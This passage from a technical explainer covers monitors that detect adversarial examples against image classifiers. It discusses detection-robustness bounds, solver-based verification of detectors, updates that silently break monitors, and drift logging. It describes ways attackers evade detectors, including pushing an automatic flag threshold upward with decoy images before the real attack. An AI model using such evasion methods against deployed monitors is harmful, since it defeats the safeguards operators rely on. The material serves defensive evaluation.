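$$d(x,x') \;\le\; d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \;=\; \varepsilon$$

This is why the budget halves. If the attacker used the full budget and sent 108, a search of 4 levels in each direction would cover 104 to 112 and might miss the clean picture. A search of 8 levels would include it but also reach 116, where the pair's guarantee does not apply.

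The search makes the new classifier impractically slow. For the traffic-sign classifier, changing each of 3,072 values by up to 4 levels in either direction gives up to 10²⁹³¹ pictures to search. But the construction needs no new training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers today more than a shortage of computing power does. A slow classifier with record accuracy would therefore still be a surprise.

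Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the claimed results for 12 of them implied a classifier much more robust than the best then known. One had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean budget of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy under attack at a budget of 1.45, where the best existing classifier reached 30%. Either the designers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification, or the attacks they tested against were too weak. Stronger attacks later broke several of the 14.

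An operator can do the same calculation from three published error rates. If the classifier gets a share *e* of clean pictures wrong, the monitor flags a share *f* of them and misses a share *m* of attacks, the pair's robust accuracy is at least

$$1 - e - f - m$$

For Vashagh and Razavi-Far's second network on CIFAR-10, the errors are about 7%, 5.6% and 57%, which leaves an implied accuracy of 30% under attack. The attack budget was 8 brightness levels. At half that budget, Tramèr gives 79% for the best classifier of 2021, so the detection claim is modest enough to believe. If a detector were claimed to miss only 2% of attacks, with the other two error rates unchanged, the implied accuracy would be 85%, and the claim would need much stronger evidence. This calculation doesn't work for papers that report only an AUC.

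The theorem also works in the other direction. A monitor that measures the distance to a change of label can check half the budget and still catch every attack on a clean picture, provided the picture is correctly labelled and itself passes the half-budget check. In the two-pixel example, with a budget of 0.2, the stop sign at (0.4, 0.4) keeps its label under any change of up to 0.1. The strongest attack moves it to (0.6, 0.6), which is within 0.1 of points labelled "stop", so the monitor flags it. The genuine speed-limit sign at (0.60, 0.65), which the full check flagged, now passes.

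The monitor is vulnerable on clean pictures that fail the half check. For example, a stop sign at (0.45, 0.45) fails it, but an attacker can move the sign to (0.65, 0.65), where the monitor accepts it as a speed-limit sign. The monitor would have raised a false alarm on the clean picture, and the attack removes that alarm.

Existing proven results closely match the theorem. Tramèr cites a classifier with a proven accuracy of 39% under changes of up to 4 levels, and a detector with a proven accuracy of 37% under changes of up to 8 levels.

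The theorem concerns the worst case within the budget, so it doesn't rule out a detector that catches only careless attackers. It also doesn't cover patches. The proof adds two changes together and relies on the sum being at most twice as large, but small patches in two different corners make a change that no single patch could make. Someone may also yet find a way to use more computing time to gain robustness.

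### Proving that no undetected attack is nearby

Joosse (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attack Detectors using Formal Verification Methods*, replaced the attack program with a solver, which either finds an example that meets a set of conditions or proves that none exists. The solver looked for a picture that

- differs from a given clean picture by at most 0.002 in every pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1;
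- gets a wrong label from the classifier;
- gets past the detector.

If the solver proves that there is no such picture, no attack program can find one either, including programs that nobody has written yet.

Joosse tested nine small detectors for handwritten digits, all trained on FGSM attacks. The best missed 2 of 9,540 FGSM attacks in an ordinary test. Joosse then gave the solver 200 clean pictures, and it found an undetected adversarial example near every one. Across the nine detectors, those that missed the fewest FGSM attacks tended to have undetected examples near the most pictures (a correlation of −0.80). Joosse attributes this to the detectors having learned to recognise FGSM at the expense of other attacks.

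One brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit picture is about 0.004 on this scale, so an attacker limited to changes of 0.002 could not alter such a picture at all. The solver could make changes that small because it worked with fractions of a level. Its examples prove that the detectors have gaps, but not that anyone could send those exact pictures to a deployed system.

The solver slowed quickly as the budget grew. Even at a budget of 0.002, each picture could need nine searches, one per wrong label, and each search took up to a minute on a classifier with one hidden layer of 32 neurons. A road-sign classifier would be far larger and would need 42 searches per picture. The solver also has to represent the detector, which is straightforward for a small network or a linear formula but not for JPEG compression or CLIP.

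A proof also covers only the pictures in the test. If the solver cleared all 200, an engineer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of similar pictures have an undetected example within the budget. The rounding caveats for stored regions also apply here.

### What an update breaks

A monitor that passes every test can stop working when the classifier changes. There is little published research on this, so the entries in the table below are inferred from how each kind of monitor works.

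| Change | Stored regions | Activation patterns | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Prove again | Record again | Set again if the score uses the classifier |
| Weights compressed to 8 bits | Prove again for the compressed network | Record again | Set again if the score uses the classifier |
| New cropping or resizing | Proofs hold, but known attacks may now fall outside | Record again | Set again |
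| New camera | Proofs hold, but source pictures may be out of date | Check on new clean pictures | Set again |
| New chip | Test the weakest corner of each region | Check for small differences | Check, along with the time limit |

Resizing is the easiest of these to overlook, because the classifier stays the same. If new software shrinks the same photograph slightly differently, a known attack can fall outside its stored region, just as an attack on a new photograph does. The monitor then stops finding matches without raising an error.

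When the classifier is new, detectors that use only the image, such as the CLIP phrases of Krakover and colleagues, need a new test only of their true positive rate, because different attacks will succeed against that classifier.

One machine needs two weeks to compute 10,000 regions, which is too long for an operator who retrains every week. An engineer can instead start from the old regions, run the new classifier on a few pictures from each, discard any region where a picture gets the right label, and give the remaining regions to the verifier. Checking an existing region takes less work than searching for a new one, though nobody seems to have measured how many regions remain adversarial after retraining.

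Until the new monitor is ready, the operator can keep the old classifier and its monitor in service and run the new pair alongside them, logging the new monitor's flags without acting on them.

### Carrying a detector over to a new network

Training a new detector for every new classifier takes data and time. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) try to reuse an existing detector instead. Their detector reads activations at four stages of the classifier, condenses each stage to 128 numbers, and scores the image using those numbers and the similarities between stages.

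When engineers switch to a new classifier, they keep the scoring part fixed and train only a converter, which turns the new network's activations into the format the scoring part expects. To help the converter, the old classifier processes the same picture, and a small network uses the old classifier's activations to correct the new ones, changing each number by at most 0.1.

The tests covered three datasets, three changes of network and four kinds of attack. In every attack, the attacker knew the detector. The table gives average AUCs.

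| Test | Old detector, unchanged | New detector from scratch | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 29.9% | 84.0% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33.6% | 89.7% | 91.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 16.1% | 81.9% | 93.8% |
| STL-10 | 40.0% | 80.3% | 77.6% |
| Only 1% of the training data | 29.9% | 78.9% | 76.4% |
| New network of a different family | 14.1% | 78.1% | 85.0% |

The first column matters most to an operator. The old detector usually gave attacked pictures lower scores than clean ones, so its AUC of 29.9% is worse than guessing. Keeping an activation detector after replacing the classifier could be worse than having none, because the operator would still trust it.

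GraphRectify's lead over a new detector is less certain. Both had the same short training, which on CIFAR-10 covered at most 12,800 pictures, counting repeats, when 42,000 were available. But the scoring part of GraphRectify had already been trained for longer on the old network, so an operator might close the gap by training the new detector for longer.

GraphRectify must also run the old classifier on every picture, which roughly doubles the computation if the old and new classifiers are similar in size. All tests used 32 by 32 pixel pictures and convolutional networks. By the bell-curve estimate, an AUC of 87.7% corresponds to catching about half of attacks at a 5% false positive rate.

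### Signs of drift

The pictures can change even if the software doesn't. Winter brings snow and low sun, a lens gets dirty, or a country introduces a new sign. An operator can notice this from a few logged numbers:

- the share of pictures flagged, for each label and each camera;
- the spread of detector scores on pictures that pass;
- the classifier's average margin and the mix of labels it returns;
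- the share of flags that reviewers judge to be false;
- how often the monitor runs out of time.

A monitor with a 1% false positive rate that checks 10,000 different signs a day should raise about 100 false alarms daily. If the signs are independent, the number will be between 80 and 120 on about 95% of days, so a day with 140 false alarms needs an explanation. Counting frames instead of signs would make ordinary variation look abnormal, because one dirty sign can cause 30 flags in a second.

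A rise in flags could mean drift or an attack, and the operator can tell which only by looking at the images. They should do this before resetting the threshold. If software raised the threshold automatically whenever flags increased, an attacker could send a stream of suspicious images, wait for the threshold to rise, and then send the real attack.

The operator cannot tell from these logs which attacks the monitor misses. To check for misses, the operator can regularly run a fixed set of known attacks through a copy of the system. If the monitor caught 95% of them in March and 80% in June, something in the system has changed, even if the number of flags in the logs stayed the same.

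### Evidence from systems in service

Very little is publicly documented about how monitors perform outside the laboratory. Published false alarm rates come almost entirely from test sets and simulations, and operators' figures are hard to find.

Records of attacks are nearly as scarce. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) notes a striking lack of documented cases of someone using a mathematically computed adversarial example to cause harm in a working system. People who want to fool a camera usually do something simpler, such as wearing a mask. The phishing pages that NIST describes also used simpler methods.

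The lack of published cases is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but operators have little reason to publish them. A successful attack may also look like an ordinary classifier mistake if no monitor or person checks for it.

Operators can estimate an upper limit on the rate of successful attacks in their own system by having people check a random sample of uploads, including ones the monitor accepted. If the classifier labeled all 30,000 uploads in a sample correctly, the operator can be 95% confident that successful attacks make up less than one upload in 10,000. In practice the sample will contain some ordinary errors, which someone will have to distinguish from any attacks.
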